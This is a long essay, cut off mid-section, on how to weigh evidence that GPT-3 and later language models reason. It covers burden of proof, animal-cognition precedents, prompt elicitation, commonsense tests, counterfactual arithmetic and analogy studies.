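Suppose a company is deciding whether to let a model answer unfamiliar legal questions without a lawyer checking. If misplaced trust would be nine times as bad as needless checking, the company should rely on the model only if p is above 90%. Now suppose a safety team is deciding whether to guard against the same model working out how to get around its restrictions. If missing precautions would be nine times as bad as needless ones, the team should take them if p is above 10%.

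Someone who thinks it 30% likely that the model reasons should therefore support the precautions and oppose the unchecked legal advice. They would be acting as if the model reasons in the first case and as if it doesn't in the second, but their belief is 30% in both. Aijaz and colleagues make the same point with a man deciding whether to climb a borrowed ladder to clean gutters. Without good evidence that the ladder is safe, he should not climb it, but he need not believe it is unsafe.

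The error-cost rule is therefore good for deciding what to do but not what to believe. Douglas thinks scientists should consider the harm their mistakes might do, but she agrees that such values have no direct place in the argument about what is true. She gives them an indirect role in choosing methods, deciding which data to trust and interpreting results. A safety team, for example, has good reason to choose tests that rarely miss an ability, and the company has good reason to choose tests that a model without the ability would rarely pass. They may run different experiments, but if they shared all their results, they should revise their probabilities in the same way.

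### One instance against all

Nostalgebraist had a separate reason for thinking that the enthusiasts should present their evidence first. In a reply to dxu, Nostalgebraist pointed out that one instance of value is enough to prove "there is value in this paper", whereas proving "there is no value in this paper" requires ruling out every possible instance. A critic can never do that, and can only consider the candidates that come to mind. Nostalgebraist considered three: few-shot prompting as a practical tool, as a demonstration that transformers are general reasoners, and as a component of human-level AI. Nostalgebraist rejected all three, but claimed only to have seen no instance of value yet.

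It was reasonable, then, to ask the enthusiasts to say what they found valuable. But the asymmetry does not carry over neatly to reasoning, because there are at least three claims one might make:

- "GPT-3 can reason about something" needs one genuine instance.
- "GPT-3 can reason in general" needs successes across many unfamiliar domains, so one instance is far from enough.
- "GPT-3 cannot reason about anything" has to rule out every instance.

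A convincing success at one invented puzzle would refute the claim that GPT-3 cannot reason about anything, but it would do little to prove that the model is a general reasoner. A failure at one puzzle counts somewhat against general reasoning but hardly at all against the claim that the model can reason about some things. Enthusiasts could overreach by treating one good result as a sign of general reasoning, and sceptics could overreach by concluding that a model that isn't a general reasoner can't reason at all.

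The same asymmetry applies to prompting. One successful prompt shows that GPT-3 can produce the answer, but showing that it cannot would require trying every prompt.

Negative claims can still be supported. In an argument from ignorance, someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Textbooks usually treat this as a fallacy, but Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, argue that such arguments can be strong or weak. "This drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects appeared" is a good argument if the tests would probably have revealed toxicity. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a very weak one, because we have no test that would reliably detect a ghost and little prior reason to expect one.

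A test's sensitivity is the probability of a positive result if the hypothesis is true, and its selectivity is the probability of a negative result if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a search for reasoning in GPT-3 would find an instance 90% of the time if the ability exists, and would never produce a false find. Finding nothing would then be 10 to 1 evidence against the ability. If the search would find an existing ability only 10% of the time, finding nothing would be just 1.1 to 1 evidence against it. In May 2020, most readers had only OpenAI's own tests to go on, and few of those tests concerned abstract reasoning. Nostalgebraist's "I have not seen any x yet" was honest, but the search behind it was not very sensitive.

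### The precedent from animal minds

Psychologists had a similar argument about animals. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, known as Morgan's canon, against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain it. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched the dog discover the trick by accident and gradually get better at it, but a passer-by who saw only the finished trick might have thought that Tony understood latches.

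If recall is a lower faculty than reasoning, Morgan's canon puts the burden of evidence on anyone who thinks that GPT-3 reasons. But philosophers and biologists have criticised the canon heavily. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, points out that we can make the mistake of crediting an animal with a faculty it lacks or of denying it one it has. To adopt a rule that guards against only the first mistake, we need some reason to think that mistake is more likely or more serious. In *Doing away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), Simon Fitzpatrick proposes dropping the canon. He argues that we should prefer whichever explanation the evidence supports, and suspend judgment if it supports neither.

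The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing to see human-like traits in animals. He argued that when two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are responsible. Otherwise, evolution would have had to produce the same behaviour in two different ways.

Sober's and Fitzpatrick's objections apply to language models without much change, but de Waal's does not, because GPT-3 and humans have no common ancestor. GPT-3 learned from human writing, which makes similar behaviour weaker evidence of similar processes, since training would push a model towards human-like text whether or not it used human-like processes. There is also no agreed scale of higher and lower faculties for neural networks, and Gwern argued that memorising can take up more room in them than computing.

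Morgan had good evidence for the lower explanation of Tony's behavior because he had seen how the dog learned, and his canon added little to that evidence. The nearest equivalents for GPT-3 are searches of its training text and studies of its internal workings, which would be useful whichever side bore the burden of evidence.

Cameron Buckner, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks that researchers often compare animals with an idealised human. They assume that people reason flawlessly, notice that an animal does not, and conclude that it cannot reason. One participant in the 2020 thread made a similar complaint about a test Nostalgebraist had proposed, in which GPT-3 would have to learn an invented arithmetic from a few examples. The participant wrote that many people would fail such a test, and that this is why IQ tests include similar questions.

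So failing this test doesn't by itself prove that GPT-3 lacks general reasoning, unless it proves the same about those people. But we usually know that a person who fails an IQ question solves unfamiliar problems elsewhere in life, and nobody had a comparable record for GPT-3.

### Performance and competence

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar of their language. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines. He argued that a fair comparison might require giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each.

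GPT-3 had to answer five-digit sums immediately, with no written working, so the comparable human test is timed mental arithmetic. Many adults who know how to add would do badly at that. GPT-3's low score is therefore weaker evidence about whether it had learned a procedure for addition than the same score would be from someone with a pencil and plenty of time.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways a human standard can mislead people who test language models. Testers may take a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability when something else caused it, such as an awkwardly worded question or too little room to write out its working. They may also dismiss a success because the model reached the answer by a method that no person would use. The second warning matters because a general reasoner need not apply rules the way people do, so an unfamiliar method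 can count as reasoning if it involves more than recall.

The distinction between performance and competence can make the claim that a model has an ability impossible to refute, because a defender can blame every failure on performance. To avoid this, the defender should name the obstacle and predict what will happen when it is removed. If GPT-3 fails at long sums because of the way its software splits up numbers, it should do better when the digits appear separately. If it does not, that explanation has failed, and the defender should be less confident that the model has the ability.

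In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. They point out that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either. Critics reply that a system can match what intelligent people write without having the abilities people use to write it.

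Chen and colleagues are right to reject a standard that people would fail, but they still need a fair one. Their case depends on whether the models' successes would be surprising if the models were not general reasoners. Their critics need to say which tasks a system without general intelligence would fail. If no behaviour would change the critics' minds, they need evidence about how the models work inside.

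### How much a success or a failure counts

Suppose a researcher gives a model an unfamiliar problem in a carelessly written prompt. In this invented example, a reasoner would fail 40% of the time because it misunderstood what the researcher wanted, and a non-reasoner would fail 80% of the time. A failure is then twice as likely from a non-reasoner (80/40), so it counts 2 to 1 against reasoning. A success is three times as likely from a reasoner (60/20), so it counts 3 to 1 in favour.

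Now suppose the researcher spends a week on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show an ability it has. The reasoner's failure rate drops to 5%, while the non-reasoner's stays at 80%. The table shows how this changes the weight of each result, and it also shows two complications.

| Invented case | Reasoner fails | Non-reasoner fails | Weight of a failure | Weight of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
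| Careless prompt | 40% | 80% | 2 to 1 against | 3 to 1 for |
| Careful elicitation | 5% | 80% | 16 to 1 against | 4.75 to 1 for |
| Careful elicitation that gives hints | 5% | 50% | 10 to 1 against | 1.9 to 1 for |
| Non-reasoner can recall the answer | 40% | 40% | none | none |

If someone starts at a 50% probability that the model reasons, a failure on the careless prompt lowers it to 33%, and a failure after careful elicitation lowers it to about 6%. Careful elicitation makes the test more sensitive, which mainly makes a failure more informative. A success becomes only somewhat more informative, because its value as evidence depends mainly on how often a non-reasoner would succeed.

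An improved prompt can also help too much, by breaking the problem into steps easy enough to help a non-reasoner as well. A success is then weaker evidence of reasoning than it was with the careless prompt. If a non-reasoner can recall the answer as often as a reasoner can derive it, neither a success nor a failure helps show which kind of system is being tested.

As with the ten arithmetic tests, the ratios multiply only if the results are independent. Five independent failures on careless prompts would count 32 to 1 against reasoning, but five failures caused by the same confusing instruction would count little more than 2 to 1.

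Sceptics and enthusiasts therefore owe different evidence about the same result. Anyone who cites a failure needs to show that a reasoner would probably have succeeded, while anyone who cites a success needs to show that a non-reasoner would probably have failed. OpenAI provided some of the evidence needed for a success by searching the training text for its three-digit sums. It did not provide the evidence needed for the failures on five-digit sums, which would have meant checking whether writing the numbers more clearly, or allowing room for written working, turned them into successes.

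## Evidence from prompting: what successes and failures show

OpenAI gave selected outsiders access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and they soon tried some of the checks missing from its paper. Gwern reported that GPT-3's arithmetic was much more accurate when the prompt wrote numbers with commas, which changes how the tokenizer splits them. Other users found that GPT-3 could solve a maths problem it had failed in one step if they rewrote the problem as a dialogue that worked through the steps. At least some of its arithmetic errors therefore came from the prompts.

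Much of the early evidence about reasoning came from informal trials in which someone typed a prompt, read the reply and posted it online.

### A physics interview

In July 2020 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, published an "interview" in which GPT-3 wrote the lines of the physicist Stephen Hawking. Turner asked where a bullet fired straight up would go if there were no gravity, and "Hawking" answered that it would keep going up forever. With gravity, it fell to the ground. Turner then supposed that gravity applied for the first three seconds after the shot and stopped forever. Few people write about such a case, so GPT-3's training text probably didn't contain the answer. At one point GPT-3 gave a figure of two minutes, which Turner checked. Two minutes of gravity would slow a bullet by about 1,176 metres per second, roughly the speed at which a fast bullet leaves the gun.

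Turner had used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game whose "Dragon" model was a version of it. In August he added a note that the game's first reply to a custom prompt had come from GPT-2 at the time. According to Gwern, the game's makers did this to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3. They had also fine-tuned the model on adventure stories, blocked certain tokens and limited its context to about the last 1,000 tokens of the conversation.

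GPT-2 wrote only the opening reply, so it can't explain the rest of the interview. Turner's influence on the result matters more, because he found he had to warm "Hawking" up with many unrelated physics questions, and he advised others to imitate the writing of clever people. He also reported keeping the first answer he got unless he said otherwise, which rules out the simplest kind of cherry-picking. But the choice of character made a big difference. When someone put the question about a world without gravity into a talk-show interview with Barack Obama, GPT-3 produced a speech in which apples fall faster than oranges because bananas are flat.

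Another participant asked "Hawking" how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each. He answered eight. GPT-3 then wrote the questioner's next line too, which corrected Hawking and gave the right answer. The participant concluded that GPT-3 had been able to answer correctly but had not shown it in Hawking's reply. That is plausible, although writing the next line also gave GPT-3 a second chance to get the answer right.

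Second chances are a problem for many of these trials. If a model has a probability p of hitting the right answer by luck, the probability of at least one lucky hit in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

One user tried about 20 times before the game replied that four plates with two cookies each hold eight cookies. A model picking at random from ten small numbers would have an 88% chance of answering correctly at least once in 20 tries, so this success provides almost no evidence. Someone else got the right answer with no warm-up by presenting the question as "Exercise 11" from a textbook.

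### The 157 commonsense tests

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, reports 157 results with every prompt and reply. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of language models, and Davis is a computer scientist at New York University. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them that August.

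Most of the 83 prompts were openings of short stories about everyday situations, which GPT-3 had to continue. Some prompts were near-duplicates. Summers-Stay ran nine of them only at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable next token, and ran the rest both at temperature 0 and at a looser setting that sometimes picks less probable tokens. Marcus and Davis marked a reply as a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and flawed if it was nearly right or barely possible. Of the 157 replies, they counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed replies.

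*GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, argued that GPT-3 learns how words go together and nothing about the world those words describe. In its best-known example, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice, cannot smell anything wrong, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

The 45% success rate is weak evidence about GPT-3's abilities. Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard, tried them on AI Dungeon first, and dropped every one that the game handled well, without recording how many. They warned readers that the totals are "essentially meaningless". If the game and the plain model had behaved identically, the plain model should have failed on nearly all the remaining prompts. Some of its 71 successes may be luck, since a prompt that gets a bad reply once can get a good one the next time. But Gwern and others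 thought that the game's fine-tuning had made the model worse. If so, Turner's interview succeeded with a weakened model, and Marcus and Davis had selected their prompts for failures that were partly due to the fine-tuning.

The temperature seems to have mattered as much as the prompts. Among the first 45 results in the published list, GPT-3 succeeded in 14 of 23 tests at temperature 0 and in only 2 of 22 at a higher temperature. In one story about a baker, a sack holds flour under several layers of potatoes. At temperature 0, GPT-3 had the baker take the potatoes out. At the higher temperature, the baker washed them and found that a rat had eaten a hole in the sack. GPT-3 tended to add more events at the higher temperature, and one strange event was enough for a failure. Temperature 0 isn't always better, however. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out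 that it makes the model repeat the same wrong answer every time, even when generating several answers and ranking them would nearly always find the right one.

Some of the marking is also debatable. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis called this a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But the prompt was already unrealistic, since nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either. Gwern also points out that readers assume a writer mentions a detail because it is relevant. A story that mentions that the drinker cannot smell anything is usually about poison, so "You are now dead" may be a good prediction of how the text continues, even though it is a bad judgement about the juice.

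Marcus and Davis had tried rewording this prompt. When they explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, and offered the two options, GPT-3 correctly chose the safe one. A guesser would be right half the time, so this success favours reasoning over guessing by at most 2 to 1. Their own objection was that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer.

Davis later found evidence for that objection. Users had stopped GPT-3 from giving serious answers to nonsense questions by telling it to reply "Yo be real" to them. Davis tested a version of this prompt that also allowed "I don't know" and included three examples, and he reported every question he ran. The prompt fixed one kind of error but caused others, as GPT-3 now sometimes replied "Yo be real" to sensible questions and said it did not know the answer to many easy ones.

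This is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice about mixing drinks. It is a weaker reason to think that GPT-3 could not reason at all, because a system can have an ability and use it erratically. Marcus and Davis moved from "unreliable" to "correlations between words, and nothing more", and their tests support only the first of these. (Davis found only a slight improvement two years later, in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022).)

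### Whether any prompt works

Gwern responded to such tests by arguing that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", where sampling means letting the model generate text. Gwern cares whether any prompt works. Arram Sabeti, a blogger who tried four slightly different prompts for the same kind of story, had likewise written in July 2020 that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. Gwern compares this to testing a child's IQ, because a child can easily do badly on purpose but is unlikely to do well by accident.

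In one of Gwern's examples, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A better prompt raised its score above 70%, against 85% for the best system at the time, so GPT-3 already had the ability when OpenAI tested it.

Gwern did not apply the principle literally, which would have left a sceptic with no possible evidence from prompting. He listed four common causes of failure: too little room in the prompt, poor wording, the way the software splits text into tokens, and random sampling. Once he had ruled these out, he was willing to consider that language models could not do the task. A sceptic who also rules them out has evidence, though not proof, that the models cannot do it.

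Gwern himself also tested GPT-3 on parity, the task of saying whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. He looked at the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers, which stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many solved examples he added. This is a much better test than counting wrong answers, because even a slight ability would have moved the probabilities to, say, 55:45. The task also directly tests rule inference, Nostalgebraist's term for working out an unfamiliar system from examples, and GPT-3 showed no sign of it.

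The result is also limited because GPT-3 had to answer immediately, and finding the parity of a string requires keeping track of every digit. Gwern thought that GPT-3 could not solve problems needing more steps than it can carry out before producing a token, but that it might solve them by writing the steps down. The test is therefore strong evidence that GPT-3 could not infer and apply this rule in one step, but weak evidence about what it could do if it wrote out its steps.

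The other half of the principle, that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge, also needs qualifying. A lucky answer after 20 attempts doesn't show that the model knows the answer, and a detailed prompt may contain most of the solution. Even a real success, such as telling apart two senses of a word, may fall well short of general reasoning.

### What a prompt measures

nost agreed that prompting underestimates models, but drew a different lesson. People make mistakes in what they write, so predicting their text well includes predicting the mistakes. If a transcript begins with a student getting a sum wrong, the most probable continuation may be that the student gets the next one wrong as well, even if the model could have produced the correct answer. A score of 50% on a maths test therefore means something different for a model than for a person. We assume that a person knows half the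 material or got tired, whereas a model may be imitating somebody weaker, or may solve a problem that says "find x" and fail the same problem when it says "solve for x".

A mouse is easier to test than a language model because it wants the food at the end of the maze and will use any ability that helps it get there. nost called this "ecological evaluation". The equivalent for a language model is to train it directly on the task, by fine-tuning or by making it part of a larger system that learns from rewards, so that the result no longer depends on how well a prompt conveys the task.

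The pseudonymous researcher janus found that this guessing affected GPT-3's translations from French. When given no examples, GPT-3 often produced a blank line or another French phrase instead of a translation. OpenAI had reported average scores, which cannot distinguish a mediocre translator from a good one that often fails to identify translation as the task. janus's results suggested that GPT-3 was closer to the second.

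Reynolds and McDonell (2021) found in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that prompts without examples could do significantly better than prompts with several. Gwern noted that OpenAI's ten examples of French translation did worse than writing "French" before the sentence and "English" after it, apparently because GPT-3 treated the ten sentences as a story to continue. Both results fit nost's view that examples may only show a model which task the user wants.

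nost's last objection concerned the person writing the prompt. Someone who reads the failed answers, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt is contributing their own understanding of language, so the test measures a human and a machine together. Turner's warm-up questions are a clear case. nost accepted that a prompt which works on every variation of a task shows that the model can do the task. The difficulty is that we can't tell how much of the work a machine could have done alone. People may also put more effort into prompts for the largest model, which makes the smaller ones look worse than they are.

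nost's main evidence that prompting misses a lot was that the much smaller BERT-Large, once fine-tuned, had roughly matched GPT-3. BERT-Large had usually seen more solved examples, but on some benchmarks only a few hundred. nost wrote in July 2021 that nobody knew what GPT-3 would do under an equally direct test, and that no amount of prompting could tell them.

In November nost corrected this, noting that a March 2021 paper had already described such a test, called P-tuning. Researchers replace the written prompt with a short string of numbers, which they train to improve the model's answers. With this method, GPT models did about as well as BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tasks. nost knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

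The correction strengthens the case that written prompts had hidden a lot of ability. If a small GPT model can match a BERT model of its own size once the prompt is good enough, it would be surprising for GPT-3 to match only a BERT model 500 times smaller than itself. But SuperGLUE tests ordinary language skills, so the hidden ability could be considerable without including general reasoning.

### Three ways to ask for a sorted list

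janus reported a cleaner example in a comment on nost's essay. The task was to put five whole numbers in order. With a description of the task in plain English, GPT-3 got 28% of the lists right. With ten solved examples, it got 50%. With no examples but a prompt written like the documentation of a function in the programming language Python, it got 76%. There are 120 ways to arrange five different numbers, so even 28% is far better than guessing.

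The Python prompt contained no extra information about how to sort. From this, janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned the pattern needed to sort lists like these, but that the English prompt often failed to bring it out.

nost suspected that there was no sorting procedure to bring out. GPT-3 had seen many programming tutorials with a short unsorted list followed by the sorted version, and could have stored them in a compressed form. A blend of those memories, together with some sense of which small numbers are greater than others, would usually put five small numbers in order. A prompt that looks like a tutorial would bring back more of the right memories. nost thought the unreliability itself was a sign of recall, and contrasted it with English grammar, which GPT-3 gets right in almost any context.

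Both readings fit the three percentages. Longer lists should help tell them apart, because a working procedure should handle lists longer than any tutorial would print, while patchy recall should break down quickly. A later commenter repeated the test on davinci-002, a newer OpenAI base model. It did very well on lists of five with every prompt, so the commenter tried lists of ten. The model scored about 60% with both the plain prompt and the Python prompt, but about 25% with 32 solved examples. With Mixtral 8x7B, another later base model, the prompt made no clear difference, and errors appeared only once the lists had about 40 numbers.

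These results count against the idea that the later models sort by patchy recall. No model could memorise a useful share of the possible lists of 40 numbers, and if the models relied on recall, their accuracy should have depended more on whether the prompt resembled a tutorial. The results are weaker evidence about GPT-3, which may have sorted by a different method. Sorting is also one of the most common programming exercises, so success at it, like success at addition, is little evidence of how models perform in unfamiliar domains.

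### Prompts and scaffolding in 2025 and 2026

For some recent models, the wording of the prompt hardly matters. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on the American law school admission test with no special prompt, an instruction to act as an expert, and a restricted answer format. On 1,037 questions, none of the eight showed a significant difference between these conditions. The leading models got 97–99% right in every condition, and for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, each model's scores were equivalent across conditions to within two percentage points. The small models' scores varied too much to establish that the prompts were equivalent.

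That is much less variation than GPT-3 showed, whose accuracy could change by tens of percentage points when researchers reordered the examples in its prompt. But a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary, and all three conditions were sensible ways to ask. Results are less reassuring when researchers look for the worst wording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a benchmark by Cao and colleagues that rewords each request in several ways. Even strong models from the openly available Llama, Mistral and Gemma families did substantially worse on their worst wording, and it was often impossible to predict which wording that would be. *Optimizing Example Ordering for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that larger models were still sensitive to the order of examples when choosing software tools, and that adding examples did not help.

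*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) had six models grade academic research using 58 prompts, and found that the choice of model usually made more difference than the prompt. For two of the models, however, a few prompts brought the grades much closer to the reference grades than other prompts did, so anyone who had tried only one prompt could have badly misjudged those models.

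Part of the variation between prompts comes from how answers are marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that fixed rules for recognising an answer often reject a correct one because of its phrasing, so a new prompt can lower the score without making the model any worse. When another language model judged whether the answers meant the same thing, scores differed much less between prompts, and the judges agreed well with human markers. But the judges' verdicts can also depend on the prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judge models the same instructions in two different wordings and found that the majority verdict changed for several questions. It used only ten questions, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

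Prompts are now only part of what surrounds a model. Developers use the word scaffolding for the software that controls a model's input, the tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. AI Dungeon was scaffolding, although its makers built it for entertainment, and it changed the results of both Turner's interview and the 157 tests. If a model can run code, a correctly sorted list may show only that it can call a sorting function. The model and its tools together may still be a general reasoner, but that is a claim about the whole system.

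A fair attempt to elicit reasoning would use several sensible prompts, developed on one set of problems and scored on another, and would report the spread of scores as well as the best one. The testers would put the same effort into every model they compare. They would let the model write out its working, check a sample of the marking by hand, and read the failures to see whether the model had attempted the task at all. If the model still failed, its defenders could no longer attribute the failure to a hastily chosen prompt.

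Fine-tuning does the most to bring out an ability a model already has, so a model that still fails after fine-tuning on similar problems probably lacks the ability. Success after fine-tuning is weaker evidence of general reasoning, because the training may have taught the model that particular kind of problem, which a general reasoner should be able to solve without such training. Sceptics who cite failures should therefore allow fine-tuning, while enthusiasts who cite successes should avoid it and choose problems the model is unlikely to have seen before.

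## Controlled tests with altered and invented problems

The safest way to find a problem that a model has not seen is to invent the rules. In a comment on the 2020 post, Nostalgebraist proposed comparing GPT-3's score on real arithmetic with its score on "fake arithmetics", in which the plus and minus signs mean something else. A model that had only learned arithmetic should do badly on these. If GPT-3 inferred rules, Nostalgebraist expected its scores on the invented systems to

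- be roughly comparable with its scores on real arithmetic, perhaps a little lower;
- be far above random guessing;
- depend more on how simple the invented rules were than on how closely they resembled real arithmetic.

The last prediction is the hardest to meet by recall. The rule "a @ b is the larger of the two numbers" is simple but unlike addition. The rule "add as usual, but count every 7 as a 4" takes longer to state, but ordinary sums still give the right answer whenever no 7 appears. A system that infers rules should do better with the first rule, while one that relies on remembered sums should do better with the second.

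One commenter thought the test was worth running if the prompt made clear that the arithmetic was invented. They suggested introducing "@" as a made-up operation and then giving examples such as 3@7 = 8. They also thought nobody should expect GPT-3 to reason better than a ten-year-old, because its training text contained little mathematics.

If many people would fail such a test, as some object, a failure is less informative, but a success is almost as informative as before. Suppose that half of all reasoners would fail, along with 98% of systems that only recall and recombine text. A failure would then count only about 2 to 1 against reasoning, but a success would count 25 to 1 in favour.

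### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took eleven tasks that language models did well and changed a rule in each to create a counterfactual version. The altered tasks included running Python programs in which lists start counting at 1 instead of 0, judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and finding guitar chords on retuned strings. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, so the results describe an older generation of models.

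In the arithmetic task, the models added two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine, so 45 + 36 makes 82 instead of 81. Someone who understands column addition has to change only the number at which a column carries.

A model might fail because it ignored the instruction about the base. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 usually passed such checks across the eleven tasks, so it usually wasn't ignoring the altered rule.

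All the models generally did much worse on the altered tasks, whether or not the prompt told them to think step by step. Some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. But the models did better than chance on most tasks.

The differences between the bases bear on Nostalgebraist's third prediction. The rule for base 9 is no more complicated than the rule for base 8, and base 16 should be harder than either because it needs six extra digits. Yet all the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which almost nobody uses. The amount of training text explains this pattern better than simplicity or closeness to base 10, neither of which fits the results. A recaller would almost certainly produce this pattern, and a pure reasoner would be unlikely to. We would also expect it from a model that had learned a separate, imperfect procedure for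 each base that appeared often in its training text.

Wu and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt. The gap narrowed but remained large for bases 9, 11 and 16, and the improvement was levelling off by the sixteenth example. This makes it less likely that the models merely misunderstood the task.

Wu and colleagues' analysis of longer sums is less conclusive. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, which they took as an effect of memorisation. But the same pattern would appear if the model had memorised no sums and was only better practised at adding in base 10. If a model gets 99% of columns right in base 10 and 90% in base 9, its accuracy on whole sums falls from 98% to 96% in base 10 and from 81% to 66% in base 9.

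In the logic task, the models had to say whether a conclusion followed from some premises. They were right more often when the premises were true, although the truth of the premises doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows. Psychologists find a similar bias in people, who accept bad arguments more readily when they like the conclusion. This result is therefore fairly likely whether the models reason like people or rely on recall.

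Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suggested that people might also do worse under the altered rules when short of time, and could adapt given time to think and revise. They also admitted that it is hard to make the two versions equally difficult, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. The extra digits could explain a small gap in accuracy between base 9 and base 10, but hardly a fall from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

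### Scores between the two predictions

A model that only reasons should do about equally well on the original and altered tasks, while a model that only recalls should do no better than chance on the altered one. Most of the scores that Wu and colleagues reported fall between these two predictions. Judging a model by which prediction its score is closer to can be very misleading.

Suppose a model that reasons would get 95% of the altered problems right, one that recalls answers would get 10%, and the model being tested gets 50 out of 100. That score is about 75 trillion times more probable if the model is recalling than if it is reasoning. If it had got 57 right, the same calculation would favour reasoning by about 57 to 1. Seven more correct answers reverse the conclusion because both hypotheses make any score near the middle almost impossible. The ratio compares two explanations that are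 both wrong, while a score near 50 is what we would expect if the model applied the rule about half the time.

A simple formula describes the mixture. Let r be the share of problems that a model solves by applying the altered rule, and g the share of the rest that it gets right in some other way:

score = r + (1 − r)g

In base 9, g may be higher than expected. When a sum needs no carrying in base 9, ordinary base-10 addition also gives the right answer, and about 24% of random two-digit sums are of this kind. A model that always added in base 10 could therefore score about 24% unless the testers left those sums out. If g is 24%, a score of 50% would mean that the model applied the base-9 rule to about a third of the problems.

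Wu and colleagues similarly concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum. They found that models and problem types with higher scores on the original tasks usually had higher scores on the altered ones too, which suggests that some skill carried over. An intermediate score should lower confidence both in the view that models only reason and in the view that they only recite.

A model that applies altered rules reliably in music but never in arithmetic could have the same average score as one that applies them unreliably in both, so a middling average does not show that a model is halfway to being a general reasoner.

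### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A dispute over analogies included the human comparison that Wu and colleagues lacked. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave the same analogy problems to students and to a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further. In one kind of problem, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. The model matched or beat the students on most kinds of problem.

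Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, who study analogy in people and machines, then altered the letter problems. They shuffled the alphabet or replaced it with symbols, and showed solvers the new order. People still did well, so the altered problems cannot have been much harder in themselves. But the GPT models' scores dropped sharply, which we would expect from a system that relied on recall but not from one that reasoned the way people do.

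Webb and his colleagues replied that the altered problems require counting as well as analogy, because the solver must find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are bad at this kind of counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code to count, it solved the altered problems about as well as people.

The reply makes the drop much weaker evidence against GPT-4's ability to reason, because a reasoner that counts badly would probably show the same drop. GPT-4 still had to work out that the last letter moves on by one place, and it would be unlikely to do this in a shuffled alphabet just by recalling similar text. But "move on by one" is a very familiar relation, so the success shows that GPT-4 could apply a known relation to new material with a computer's help, not that it could discover an unfamiliar one.

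Around the same time, Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, tested the model on 21 problems, most of which he had made up. The rest were disguised versions of known ones. He read GPT-4's explanations as well as its answers, and questioned it further when it went wrong. By his account GPT-4 solved none of them, and he concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

How much this result counts depends on what an imperfect reasoner would have scored. If the results were independent, a system that solved half of such problems would have about a one in two million chance of failing all 21, while one that solved a tenth of them would have about an 11% chance. The test is therefore strong evidence that GPT-4 was not a competent reasoner on these problems, but much weaker evidence that it could not reason at all.

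Arkoudas rejects the excuse that people make mistakes too. He argues that careless people correct themselves when asked, whereas GPT-4's errors persisted and showed that it lacked basic concepts, such as what it means for one statement to follow from another. He also says that untrained people do not reason reliably. If so, their scores on the same 21 problems would have been a useful comparison.

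### GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluation

Developers may have trained their models on GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of its questions into templates and filled each with new names and numbers to make 50 variants. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on these 5,000 variants, called GSM-Symbolic, than on the originals, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

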